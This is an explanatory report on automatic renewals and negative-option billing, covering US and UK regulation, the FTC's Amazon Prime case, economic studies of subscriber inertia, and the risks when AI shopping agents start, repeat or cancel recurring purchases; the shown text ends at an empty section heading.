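# Automatic renewals, negative-option billing and AI agents that make recurring purchases

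## What negative-option billing is, and how AI agents enter it

Under negative-option billing, a customer pays unless they act to prevent it. Streaming services, gyms, newspapers and software makers commonly sell this way. The customer agrees once, and the seller then charges a stored card every month or year until the customer cancels. AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take actions such as placing orders for a person, now accept and cancel some of these subscriptions on behalf of a principal, the person whose money the agent spends.

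The Telemarketing Sales Rule, a US federal regulation on selling by telephone, defines a "negative option feature" as any provision under which the seller treats as acceptance "the customer's silence or failure to take an affirmative action" to refuse the goods or end the agreement (*§ 310.2 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), the US statute on online negative options, uses the same definition.

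The definition covers even customers who never agreed to anything. On 1 January 1995, Canadian cable operators added a package of specialty channels to their subscribers' line-ups and billed for it by default. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) credits this episode with bringing the term into Canadian politics. Legislation banning the practice passed in 1999. An ordinary subscription is less brazen because the customer does agree at the start. The seller then treats the customer's silence as agreement to each renewal.

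### The four forms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sorts negative options into four forms in its notice *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

The most old-fashioned form is the prenotification plan, in which the seller announces each item in advance and ships it unless the customer declines. A book club, for example, sends a notice naming next month's book, and a member who does nothing gets the book and the bill. The FTC's 1973 Negative Option Rule covers only this form, and in 2024 FTC staff estimated that it applied to just 25 sellers.

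In a continuity plan, the customer agrees in advance to receive regular deliveries, such as bottled water, or ongoing service until they cancel. An automatic renewal extends a contract that would otherwise end. For example, when a one-year magazine subscription runs out, the publisher starts and bills another year unless the reader has cancelled.

A free-to-pay conversion begins with a trial. A streaming service, for example, might cost nothing for the first month and full price from the second unless the customer cancels in time. Some sellers charge a small fee for the trial instead, and the later price can be much higher. In January 2026 the FTC accused JustAnswer, a site where people put questions to experts, of promoting a price of $1 to $5 and then billing some customers as much as $125 a month. According to Rijo, trial conversions generate more complaints than any other form of negative-option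 billing.

### One charge from sign-up to cancellation

A single subscription can combine these forms. Amazon Prime, a paid membership with delivery and other benefits, can begin as a free trial, convert to a paid plan and then renew every month. Its workings are unusually well documented because the FTC sued over them and the US District Court for the Western District of Washington described them screen by screen in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025).

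Amazon enrolled shoppers in Prime while they were buying something else. In the checkout Amazon used until October 2022, many shoppers saw a page offering free delivery. In one version, an orange button read "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery", and clicking it enrolled the shopper in Prime. The only way past the page without joining was a link that began "No thanks". A shopper who clicked the button and then abandoned the purchase had still joined. Shoppers did not have to enter a card number on this page, because Amazon charged the card they had entered a page earlier or saved on a previous visit.

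Prime then renewed at $12.99 a month in the version the court quotes. Amazon argued that a member accepts the offer only once, by clicking, and afterwards merely keeps to the bargain, so silence never counts as acceptance and ROSCA does not apply. The court conceded that monthly payments don't always mean separate contracts, since a person hired for a year on monthly pay has only one. But Prime's terms set a price for each month of service and let the member leave at any time, so the court held that the contract divides. Each payment works as if the two sides had made a separate agreement for that month, which the member accepts by saying nothing. On this reading, a subscription is a series of small purchases, most of which the customer never actively decides on, and one can sensibly ask whether the customer wanted any particular charge.

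To cancel online, a member had to go through a series of pages that Amazon internally called Iliad. The first page had a "Cancel My Benefits" button, which led to a page of alternative plans without canceling anything. Another click led to a third page, where a button showing an end date ended the membership. Members who left before clicking it remained enrolled and continued to be charged. Amazon cut the sequence to two pages in March 2023.

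These stages all depend on the seller's authority to charge the card, which continues without any action from the customer. When a card expires or goes missing and the bank issues a new one, the subscriber typically has to give the seller the new details, so doing nothing that month ends the subscription instead of extending it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large US payment card network and found that cancellations jumped in the replacement month at all ten subscription services studied. Subscribers to ten different services are unlikely to have all lost interest just when their cards were replaced, which suggests that some had been paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted. Others may have liked the service well enough but not wanted to enter a new card number.

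Card networks also set their own rules. Since April 2020, Visa has required merchants to label the first charge after a trial, so that customers who read their bank statements can see that the trial has become a paid subscription.

### Inertia, inattention and switching cost

Inertia is the tendency to leave an arrangement running after it has stopped being worth its price, and each charge after that point is an unwanted payment. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) defines a person as inert if, holding their preferences fixed, being subscribed now makes them more likely to be subscribed next period. Inertia is hard to measure because it has to be separated from preferences. A payment record alone doesn't show whether someone who has paid for the same newspaper for twenty years still likes it or stopped reading it years ago.

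Inattention and switching costs are the causes of inertia that matter most for billing. Inattention means the customer does not think about the charge. Switching costs are the time, effort or annoyance of cancelling, which can deter a customer who does think about it.

Einav and colleagues build a small model of each cause. In both, the value a subscriber gets from the service drifts from month to month, and a subscriber free of inertia would cancel as soon as it fell below the price. The inattention model adds a probability, λ, that the subscriber reconsiders in a given month. If λ is 0.2, the subscriber reconsiders once every five months on average, whatever the service is worth by then. In the switching-cost model, the subscriber reconsiders every month, but cancelling has a cost, κ, so the subscriber stays until the value falls far enough below the price to justify that cost.

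The two causes call for different remedies. A one-click cancel button greatly helps people who are stuck partway through a long cancellation process, and a reminder greatly helps people who have forgotten that the subscription exists, but neither helps the other group.

It is not settled which cause dominates. Einav and colleagues could not separate the two in their data, so they estimated a model of each. They think inattention is probably the stronger force, but they call their evidence circumstantial. Part of that evidence is a 2021 survey by the consultancy West Monroe, in which nearly 90% of respondents underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The size of the charges also suggests inattention, because someone who was aware of a $15 monthly charge and thought ahead would have little reason to pay $360 over two years to avoid an hour of annoyance.

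Procrastination fits neither category well, because a person may know about the charge and find cancelling easy but still keep putting it off. Miller and colleagues combine forgetting, postponing and reluctance to think about the matter into one monthly probability of inaction. That is good enough for predicting payments but less helpful for choosing a remedy, since a procrastinator may need a deadline more than a reminder.

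### The case for automatic renewal

Someone who relies on a home-security service does not want it to lapse because an email went unread. The FTC granted in its March 2026 notice that negative options "can provide substantial benefits for sellers and consumers". Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, credited them with "lowering transaction costs and ensuring consumers receive uninterrupted service" (quoted in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*). These remarks carry more weight than they would from a seller, because the FTC regularly sues over these practices and both remarks accompanied a request for comment on possible new rules.

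Mufarrige also complained of difficult cancellation and unlawful retention tactics. The FTC counted at least 33 complaints a day about negative options in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025. The rise may reflect worse conduct, more subscriptions or a greater willingness to complain. Complaints are a poor measure of inattention, because people do not complain about charges they have not noticed.

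The benefit and the harm of automatic renewal are hard to separate. A subscriber who has to reconfirm every month, Rijo observes, "will sometimes forget and sometimes reconsider". Automatic renewal continues the subscription in both cases, which helps customers who would have forgotten but mostly benefits the seller when customers would have reconsidered. Any design that restores the chance to reconsider will also bring back some accidental lapses, and the size of that loss depends on how many subscribers still want what they are paying for.

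Lower prices are a less certain benefit of automatic renewal. Sellers save money when they do not have to win each customer again every month, and competition may lead them to pass on some of the savings. Expected renewals also pay for free trials. But when some of those renewals are unwanted, customers who forget to cancel subsidize the deals of those who remember. Einav and colleagues do not model price changes, so their estimates cannot show how much of the savings reaches customers.

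### Three roles for an agent

An AI agent can accept a recurring offer from a seller, hold a standing instruction to buy, or watch for charges and cancel them. One product may do all three, but each exposes the principal to a different risk.

An AI agent that accepts offers faces the same choice as the Prime shopper who saw the orange button. Buy for Me, a feature of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping assistant, buys eligible products from other companies' online stores using the customer's primary address and credit card. If an agent like this reaches a checkout with a trial or renewal term attached, its click can start a recurring charge on a screen the customer never sees.

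A standing instruction gives authority once for later purchases to be made without asking again. An example is "Keep us in dog food, and don't pay more than $40 a bag." Amazon's Auto Buying, which orders an item when it reaches a price the customer has set, is a commercial version. To the principal this can feel much like a subscription, since purchases continue without new approval. The difference is that the seller writes the terms of a negative option and gains when the customer forgets, while the principal can include a price ceiling, a number of purchases or an end date in a standing instruction, if the product allows it and the principal thinks of it.

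Some automated purchases don't need such authority. The same Amazon assistant offers Scheduled Actions, which can fill a cart for the customer to review before checkout, according to Axios's *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*. The customer doesn't have to remember to fill the cart but still actively chooses whether to buy.

When an agent acting on a standing instruction signs up for a subscription, two permissions continue by default. The principal has authorized the agent to act and the seller to charge the principal's card. Revoking the first permission does not revoke the second, so a principal who deletes the agent can keep paying for what it subscribed to. A principal who cancels with the seller but forgets to withdraw the instruction may find that the agent has signed up again.

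In the third role, the agent helps customers cancel subscriptions they might otherwise keep through inertia. Rocket Money, a personal-finance company, sells an agent called Rowan that monitors a customer's accounts, texts them about a forgotten subscription or a trial nearing its end, and starts the cancellation if they reply "cancel" (Devereux, 2026, *What Is Rowan?*). It was first released to select subscribers, according to DBusiness' *Rocket Money in Detroit Debuts AI Agent Rowan to Monitor Client Finances*. General-purpose agents can also cancel subscriptions, and Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to cancel Netflix and my other subscriptions* gives instructions for doing so with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Rowan is itself a subscription, at $15 a month, an irony that Einav and colleagues had already noted about the business of finding and cancelling unwanted subscriptions.

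### How far evidence about people carries over

The card-replacement study and the newspaper experiment by Miller and colleagues both observed human customers. Their findings bear on agents because delegated purchases are still charged to a person's card, and the charges recur until that person, or something acting for them, notices and stops them. Delegation could make matters worse. Somebody who clicked through a sign-up page might remember it, but a principal whose agent did the clicking may have nothing to remember. An agent that buys something and ends its session also won't reconsider the purchase months later, so its λ is zero unless somebody has arranged for it to look again.

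The analogy may fail because software with access to the account can check every charge on the day it appears, which puts λ at 1. If the software can also work through the cancellation pages, the switching cost falls to the effort of a one-word reply. No subscriber in these studies had that kind of help, so an estimate of how long people leave subscriptions running could be far too high for someone with competent monitoring software.

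An agent can see a charge more easily than it can judge whether the service is still worth paying for. It can spot two subscriptions to the same streaming service, as in one of Devereux's examples, but it cannot easily tell whether a customer has given up on a gym membership or means to use it again in January. So it has to ask, as Rowan does, and the customer may overlook the question just as they overlooked the charge. In Devereux's example, the cancellation waits for a reply, so a customer who ignores the text keeps paying. An agent with authority to cancel on its own judgement would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes cancel a service the customer wanted to keep.

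The watcher is also limited to the information it can access. Rowan, for instance, finds new trials through the customer's email, so it may miss a trial whose notices go to another address until the first charge. If the company that supplies the agent also sells the subscription, it loses revenue with every successful cancellation.

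## How much people pay for subscriptions they no longer want

Payment records do not show how much subscribers value a service, so economists have looked for moments when a subscription ends unless the customer acts to renew it. If many people who had paid every month leave at such a moment, some of them had probably stopped wanting the service earlier.

### What happens when a bank replaces a card

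Einav and colleagues studied transactions on a US card network between August 2017 and December 2021. Each record shows the merchant, the card, the amount and the date, and an account identifier links each old card to its replacement. When a card is replaced, the customer must enter the new details to keep a subscription, which makes continuing it an active choice. The timing of replacements is also useful for research because cards expire or go missing whether or not their owners still use the subscription.

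The researchers started from a list of 69 subscription services and found 57 in the data. They dropped 31 that averaged fewer than 500,000 monthly subscribers in the data. They also dropped services with long contracts, a lot of non-subscription sales, very short subscriptions, recent launches or non-monthly billing. Ten services remained, covering entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. The researchers call them A to J because an agreement with the data provider keeps the names secret.

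The unit of analysis is one card account's subscription to one service. From about 28 million such subscriptions, the researchers kept the 870,358 in which the new card arrived exactly 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up and the card account stayed in use for all 25 months of observation. Many people quit after a single month, so the researchers treated the first month as a trial and left it out, which reduced the sample to 635,021. The results therefore describe people who stayed past the first payment at large services that bill monthly.

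In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points on average. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months, according to the appendix by Einav and colleagues. The drop is spread over two months because the data don't give the exact date of each replacement. Service I lost 15 points a month during replacement and 1 point a month otherwise, while service G lost 5 points during replacement and 3 otherwise. A graph in the US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* (2023) shows one service's retention falling from about 75% to 52% when cards changed a year after sign-up.

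Some of these people may have moved the subscription to another card. The researchers found few signs that customers had abandoned the new card. Grocery transactions returned to their old level, and gas purchases came within 0.2% of theirs. But this check would miss someone who used the new card for groceries and gave the streaming service a different one. Because the data do not link a person's separate accounts, that subscriber would count as having cancelled. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because some merchants can obtain new card details automatically. Their subscribers never have to decide whether to keep the subscription, which would make the measured drop too small.

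The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of sellers. It followed about 117,000 subscriptions to 1,225 services from October 2015 to October 2018 and compared those that had a rejected card payment with those that did not. Subscriptions with a rejected payment ended at a 70% higher rate. After 1,000 days, 14% of them were still active, compared with 32% of the others.

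The authority's survey of Danish consumers suggests that payments are rarely rejected because people are short of money, which could itself lead them to cancel. Expired cards were the most common cause of rejection, only 7% of those affected blamed their finances, and poorer households did not report more rejections than richer ones. If anything, grouping subscriptions by whether a payment was rejected biases the comparison against the finding, because a subscription has to last long enough to have a payment rejected.

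Neither study included a survey of whether the people who left had wanted to. The records don't distinguish someone who missed the email about a failed payment from someone who had forgotten about the subscription for a year. The share of the drop that represents unwanted payments depends on why people left.

### Two models of the same drop

Einav and colleagues fitted their inattention model and their switching-cost model to the same retention data. Both begin with v, the value of a month's service to the subscriber minus its price. It changes from month to month according to

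vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ is the fraction of last month's value that carries over and ε is a random shock that averages zero. For most of the services ρ came out very close to 1, so a subscriber's liking for the service wanders without any strong pull upwards or downwards. New subscribers all start with v above zero, since otherwise they would not have joined. A third quantity, η, is the average starting value. If it is small, many people joined when they were barely persuaded.

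In the inattention model, λ is the chance that a subscriber reconsiders the subscription in a given month. A card replacement raises λ to 1 for that month, so everyone for whom the subscription is no longer worth its price leaves immediately.

In the switching-cost model, suppose the price is $15 and κ, the cost of cancelling, is $5. The subscriber keeps paying until the service is worth less than $10 to them. In the month their card is replaced, they must enter the new card details to renew, which has the same $5 cost in the model, so they stay only if the service is worth more than $20.

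The models differ in who leaves. Under inattention, everyone who leaves valued the service at less than $15. With switching costs, the people who leave valued it at anywhere from $10 to $20, and the upper half of that group thought it was worth what they paid. The whole drop therefore counts as relief from unwanted payments only if inattention is the cause.

For each service, the researchers simulated thousands of subscribers and adjusted the three quantities in each model until the simulated retention curves matched the real ones. The shape of a curve helps distinguish the effects of these quantities. A nearly flat curve with a sharp drop at card replacement suggests a low λ, because few people leave until something prompts them to look at their subscription. Service I has this shape, with a λ of 0.045 and a loss of more than 30% of subscribers at replacement. A steady decline with a small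 drop at replacement suggests a higher λ, as at service G, where it is 0.50.

The average λ across the ten services is 0.18, which means a subscriber reconsiders the subscription about once every five or six months. The interval is about 22 months at service I and about two months at service G.

The switching costs are harder to believe. At the median service, κ is 0.8 times the average new subscriber's surplus, which is the service's monthly value to them minus its price. At three services, κ is at least three times that surplus. The authors call some of these figures "implausibly big". Part of the difficulty may be that the model's subscribers compare the cost of cancelling with only the current month's loss. If they also considered every future month's loss, it would take an even larger κ to explain why they stayed.

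The retention curves cannot show whether inattention or the effort of cancelling keeps people subscribed, because a card replacement both draws attention to the subscription and makes leaving effortless. Services with a low estimated λ in one model tend to have a high estimated κ in the other, with a correlation of −0.92. The two models fit about equally well for five services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the other five. Separating the causes would take an event that changes only one of them, such as a reminder that leaves the cancellation process unchanged.

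The paper leans towards inattention mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It cites two studies that compared the causes directly, one of Danish mortgages and one of US prescription-drug insurance, and both found that inattention mattered more. In the West Monroe survey, the average respondent spent more than three times their first guess on subscriptions, though someone can underestimate the total and still want everything in it. The implausibly large switching costs also suggest inattention.

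### What inertia is worth to sellers

Einav and colleagues used their fitted models to simulate 100,000 subscribers to each service over ten years and compared the seller's revenue with and without inertia. In the inattention model, inertia raises revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% at service G to 230% at service B. Affected subscribers at service B stay for an average of 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if they paid full attention. At service G, the averages are 23.8 and 20.4 months. In the switching-cost model, the revenue increase averages 120% and ranges from 17% to 259%.

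An 87% increase means that the seller would lose about 47 of every 100 dollars it takes in if subscribers were fully attentive. Some of those 47 dollars may still be payments that subscribers want to make, because the simulation assumes that anyone who cancels never returns. About 20% of real subscribers who stopped for two months or more came back during the study's 25 months. Someone who doesn't enjoy the service in spring but forgets to cancel may enjoy it again in autumn. The model counts the autumn payments as revenue from inertia, even though the subscriber is then happy to pay.

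The 120% figure is an even poorer measure of harm. It compares automatic renewal with a system in which every subscription ends each month unless the subscriber makes the effort to renew. Some people would then let a service lapse even though they value it at more than its price, and the figure includes their payments as gains from inertia too.

Both averages also depend on modelling choices, the revenue increase much more than λ. The appendix to Einav and colleagues' paper reports four variations on the inattention model, which let attention change over time or assume that some subscribers do not reconsider even when their card changes. Across these variations, the average λ, which measures how often people reconsider, stays between 0.16 and 0.18. The average revenue increase from inattention ranges from 108% to 208%, compared with 87% in the main model.

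All these simulations also hold the number of sign-ups fixed. The newspaper experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that people partly foresee that they will be slow to cancel. If so, some avoid signing up for automatic renewal, and sellers gain less than the simulations imply.

Inertia costs some subscribers more than others. The researchers treated having ever taken a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, as a sign of low financial sophistication. The 1.4% of cardholders who had done so had an average λ of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for everyone else, and inertia raised revenue from them by 227%, compared with 87% for other cardholders. The researchers found no meaningful differences by the demographics of cardholders' neighbourhoods.

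### The cost to one subscriber

An estimate of λ can be turned into a rough bill. Suppose a service loses its value to a subscriber for good just before a payment date. With probability λ, they reconsider in time and pay nothing more. Otherwise they pay once and face the same odds the next month. The chance of making at least one unwanted payment is 1 − λ, the chance of making at least two is (1 − λ)², and so on. Adding up the whole series gives the expected number of unwanted payments:

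(1 − λ) / λ

For a subscription at $15 a month, the results are as follows.

| λ | Expected unwanted payments | Expected cost | Chance of paying for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (service G) | 1 | $15 | under 0.1% |
| 0.18 (average) | 4.6 | $68 | 9% |
| 0.04 (service I, rounded down) | 24 | $360 | 61% |

When λ is low, small differences in it change the cost a lot. Service I's unrounded estimate of 0.045 gives $318 instead of $360. For the same reason, the cost at the average λ is not the average cost. Calculating the cost for each of the ten services and then averaging gives about $114, because the least-watched subscriptions run for so long. Chance also affects how much each subscriber pays. With a λ of 0.18, more than half of subscribers make three unwanted payments or fewer, while 9% make at least twelve.

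The formula assumes that everyone has the same λ and that losing interest does not change it. A person who never opens an app may be less likely to think of it, in which case the true cost is higher than the formula's estimate. The formula also doesn't subtract any value the person still gets from the service. If the service is still worth $10 a month to someone paying $15, then $68 of unwanted payments leaves them only about $23 worse off.

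Gym attendance records make it possible to check these numbers against behaviour, because they show whether members turn up. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, using the cards that staff swiped at each visit. Members could choose a monthly contract that renewed automatically, an annual contract that expired, or payment by the visit. At the two more expensive clubs, a ten-visit pass cost $10 per visit.

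Monthly members who paid the full rate, without an employer's subsidy, visited 4.4 times a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money with the pass. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member paid $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with the pass.

Most of that $614 comes from choosing the wrong contract, and a member who pays $17 for a visit may still think it worth the money. The delay before cancelling is a better measure of unwanted payments. On average, a monthly member's contract ended 2.31 full months after their last visit, which cost them $187. For one member in five, the gap was at least four months. By the paper's calculation, a rational member who needed at most a letter or a trip to the club to cancel would wait only a few days.

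If the membership lost its value to members at their last visit, a delay of 2.31 payments corresponds to a λ of about 0.30, which is within the range from the card data. The match is rough because some members may have stopped going but still meant to return, and others may have lost interest but kept going once a month.

"Paying Not to Go to the Gym" favors overconfidence over forgetting as the explanation. It suggests that members overestimated both how often they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel. In a survey of 48 people at a shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members in the club data averaged 4.2 visits. An overconfident member knows about the charge but keeps paying because they expect to go more often next month.

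The annual contract, unlike the monthly one, ended automatically after twelve months. Annual members paid no more on average than they would have paid by the visit, partly because they received a discount for committing. Monthly members paid extra for the option to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after the first year.

### National totals

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023), an impact assessment of proposed subscription rules, estimated that UK consumers were spending £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions. That is about 6% of the £26 billion they spent on subscriptions outside regulated sectors such as energy and telecoms.

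Most of the figure comes from multiplying survey results. The department estimated that UK adults held 155 million subscriptions, that they wanted to cancel about 5% of them, and that the average price was £14.19 a month. This comes to £1.4 billion over twelve months, using the unrounded percentage. A similar calculation for fixed-term contracts that had renewed automatically added £220 million.

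The £1.6 billion estimate relies on uncertain inputs. The price came from a survey that recruited people through a cashback website, whose users may manage their money differently from other people. Estimates of the unwanted share ranged from 2% to 10%, and estimates of the price ranged from about £12 to £19. Using both low values gives a total of £0.53 billion, and using both high values gives £3.89 billion. The UK government's *Consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts regime* later repeated the £1.6 billion estimate but did not produce a new one.

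The department counted a subscription as unwanted if the customer wanted to cancel it and had made at least one payment since deciding to. People who have completely forgotten a subscription cannot say in a survey that they want to cancel it, so the estimate leaves out the clearest cases of inattention. However, the department acknowledged that unwanted spending overstates the harm, because people may still get something from a service they would rather not pay for.

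These choices partly explain why the UK share is 6% while inertia accounts for nearly half of revenue at a typical service in the American simulations. The UK figure covers only customers who know they want to leave, whereas the US figure includes every payment that fully attentive customers would not have made, including some from people who had come to like the service again. The true share of unwanted payments could be well above the UK figure and well below the US one, and no study has measured it directly.

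The department also asked why people had not cancelled. Of those it counted as holding unwanted subscriptions, 35% kept forgetting, 42% had not got round to it and 23% had tried and failed. This is rare direct evidence on causes, and it suggests that difficult cancellation is a substantial problem but not the main one. Only 69 people answered, so sampling error alone could move each share by about ten percentage points. The split probably understates inattention, since it leaves out subscriptions people had forgotten entirely.

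Free trials account for a large part of the total. In a YouGov survey, 47% of respondents said they had ever signed up for a rolling subscription by accident, and about half of those had done so in the past year. The department estimated that 3.6 million unwanted subscriptions at any one time had begun as free or cheap trials, costing £602 million a year. The estimate assumes that people pay for such a subscription for two and a half months before cancelling. For subscriptions of all kinds, the department put the average delay between wanting to cancel and cancelling at 3.6 months. This excludes any earlier months in which the customer had not noticed the charge.

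The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority surveyed 1,200 people and found that 22% had kept paying for subscriptions they no longer used, did not get enough value from their subscriptions, or both. Denmark has no comparable total for this spending, and the United States has no official one. In its March 2026 notice, the FTC asked the public how much consumers spend on negative options they don't use, and how much they spend after trying to cancel.

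### Why complaints cannot fill the gap

MediaPost's *FTC Revisits 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules* reports that the FTC has received more than 100,000 complaints about negative options and related practices in five years. Consumers submit these complaints on their own initiative. They come from all 50 states and name hundreds of companies, which shows that the problem extends beyond a few rogue sellers.

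Complaint counts are a poor measure of how common unwanted charges are. The FTC receives about 33,000 complaints a year at the 2025 rate of just over 90 a day. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the agency about a 2022 poll by the financial website Bankrate, which found that 51% of US adults had at some time incurred unwanted subscription charges. That is more than 100 million people. The poll covered charges at any time in people's lives and let them decide what "unwanted" meant, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain.

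Customers complain to the FTC only if they notice a charge, think it is wrong, know that the FTC takes complaints and consider the effort worthwhile. These conditions filter out some kinds of customers more than others. A customer who spent an hour on the phone trying to cancel is angry and has a story to tell, while one who discovers a $12 monthly charge after two years is more likely to blame themselves. Complaints therefore over-represent switching costs and deception relative to inattention, even if inattention costs people more in total. Complaint counts also aren't adjusted for company size, so a company with many complaints may simply have many customers.

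This matters for regulation because the FTC must show that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent before it can make a rule against it. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, a law firm's analysis, interprets the agency's request for data as an attempt to meet that standard. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments re Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*, from a free-market advocacy group, argued that difficult cancellation may be too rare to justify a new rule and pointed to reports that more people are cancelling subscriptions. But a cancellation shows only that someone ended a subscription, not how long they had been paying for it after they stopped wanting it. A subscriber who cancels in June may have stopped using the service in January, and cancellations would also be expected to rise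 if more people were discovering charges they had forgotten.

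## Whether people foresee their own inertia when they sign up

Card records show only people who have already subscribed. They omit anyone who refused an automatically renewing offer for fear of forgetting to cancel. Others who know they tend to forget may subscribe only if the price makes up for the months they expect to waste, so some people in the data may have counted the later charges as part of the price. Einav and colleagues set these possibilities aside by assuming that people who sign up don't think about how slow they will be to cancel.

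To test for foresight, researchers have to observe people before they subscribe and vary what happens if they later do nothing. Miller and colleagues did both in their newspaper experiment.

### A million readers at a paywall

The newspaper is a large, unnamed European daily. Between May and August 2018, half of the new readers who reached its paywall entered the experiment, and the analysis covers 1,389,869 of them. Each reader saw one of eight trial offers. A trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and either renewed automatically or ended by itself. After any of these trials, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month.

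Readers on an automatically renewing trial kept paying unless they cancelled by phone, letter or email, or through a contact page. Those whose trial ended by itself could continue with one click, and the newspaper sent them several emails inviting them to do so. Sign-up took the same steps for both, except in one of the eight groups, where a technical error let readers skip the payment details. The researchers left that group out of the main analysis.

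They followed subscriptions for 20 months after the trial. They counted anyone with any subscription to the newspaper as a subscriber, including readers who turned down the trial but bought a day pass.

| Outcome | Automatic renewal compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Share of days subscribed, first months after the trial | 20% to 38% higher |
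| Share of days subscribed, from about a year on | lower |
| Readers who subscribed at any point after the trial period | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any point, trial included | 23% fewer |

Few readers subscribed under any offer (about 0.28%, or 3,844 people, during the trial period), so these large percentages describe changes in a small group. The renewal term still mattered far more than the price of the trial. Charging €0.99 for the trial instead of nothing cut sign-ups during it by 9%, and that effect soon faded. The researchers roughly calculated that automatic renewal put off as many readers as a price rise of about €4 would.

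Automatic renewal brought the newspaper more revenue once the trials ended. Its cumulative revenue lead stayed at about 2.5 cents per reader, on an average of 29 cents, but by month 16 the lead was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. On these figures, a publisher could reasonably choose automatic renewal if it cares about revenue, but not if it wants a large readership.

### What a refusal reveals

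The two trials gave the same access at the same price and differed only in what happened when they ended. Readers who ignored the ending, or felt sure they would cancel in time, had no reason to prefer either. The 35% gap therefore suggests that many readers expected to be slow to cancel and so avoided the trial that required it.

To quantify the gap, Miller and colleagues fitted a model with three types of reader. Some are not inert and cancel as soon as they want to. The others are inert, and either know it (the "sophisticated") or wrongly believe they will cancel on time (the "naive"). Refusals of the trial indicate how many readers are sophisticated. Naive readers accept the trial as readily as anyone, but can be identified later because they stay subscribed without wanting to.

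By these estimates, 46% of readers are inert. An inert reader who wants to cancel fails to do so in 85% of months, which gives a λ of 0.15, close to the average of 0.18 from the card records. Only 8% of inert readers, or about 4% of all readers, are naive.

A rough calculation shows why a sophisticated reader would refuse the trial. Someone who wants only the trial, and has one chance to cancel before each payment, has an 85% chance of paying the first €19.99, a 72% chance of paying the second, and a 61% chance of still being subscribed when the price rises to €34.99. Over the whole series of payments, the expected bill is about €175 for a trial advertised at €0.99 or less.

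Browsing records support the view that readers who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal did not want to. Among readers still subscribed after the two-week €0.99 trial, about half of those on automatic renewal did not visit the site at all in the next two weeks, compared with 9% of those who had actively renewed. The groups are small, at 85 and 75 people, and two weeks is a short time to judge by.

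It is less certain that readers refused because they foresaw their own inertia. Even a reader who would never forget to cancel might refuse because cancelling could mean a phone call, or because the renewal term made the newspaper look untrustworthy. The researchers found signs of the second reaction, which they call "spite". Readers who had seen the automatic-renewal offer remained less likely to subscribe long after it ended, when everyone faced the same contracts. The researchers included both motives in their model and estimated that both are small, but a distaste that wore off quickly would still be mistaken for foresight.

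In the model, inert readers also either know exactly how inert they are or have no idea. Many people are probably in between. They might, for example, expect to pay for one month they don't want and end up paying for six.

The 8% figure is therefore sensitive to the method used. It rises to 17% when the researchers change which subscribers they count. When they replace forgetting with cancellation costs that vary from month to month, the estimate is 13%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 77%, though that model fits the data less well. In an April 2023 draft that used 2.1 million readers and a different model, Miller and colleagues estimated that between a third and two-fifths of inert readers were naive, and that automatic renewal reduced take-up by 24% rather than 35%. Every version shows that many readers avoid automatic renewal when they can see it, but it is much less certain how many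 inert readers remain unprotected.

### What foresight does to estimates of harm

The experiment shows that looking only at subscribers can be misleading. Among readers who took a trial, the rate of conversion to a paid subscription was 1,200% higher under automatic renewal. But that comparison leaves out readers who saw the offer and declined it. Across all readers, automatic renewal produced fewer subscribers.

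In a set of slides titled *Discussion*, Avner Strulov-Shlain, who co-authored the experiment, applied this point to the card-replacement study. Strulov-Shlain argued that if customers are sophisticated and have alternatives, estimates based on existing subscribers overstate how much sellers earn from inattention and understate how much safeguards would help customers. More people would subscribe if the risk of getting stuck were lower. People who now refuse miss out on a trial or service they would have liked, and counts of unwanted payments leave out that loss.

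The objection has less effect on the estimates of harm among people who do pay. Unlike naive readers, who don't foresee their inertia, sophisticated readers who accept the offer have weighed the likely waste against the benefits, so their later charges are partly a price they agreed to. By the model's estimates, naive readers make up 4% of the readership but as much as 20% of automatic-renewal subscribers in the first months at full price, and they account for almost all of those who are paying more than the newspaper is worth to them. Their share is higher among subscribers because sophisticated readers are more likely to decline the offer.

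The 87% revenue gain in the card study is therefore a poor estimate of what a seller would lose by giving up automatic renewal, because the seller would also attract new customers. It is still reasonable evidence of how long inattentive subscribers keep paying.

### How sellers price for both kinds of customer

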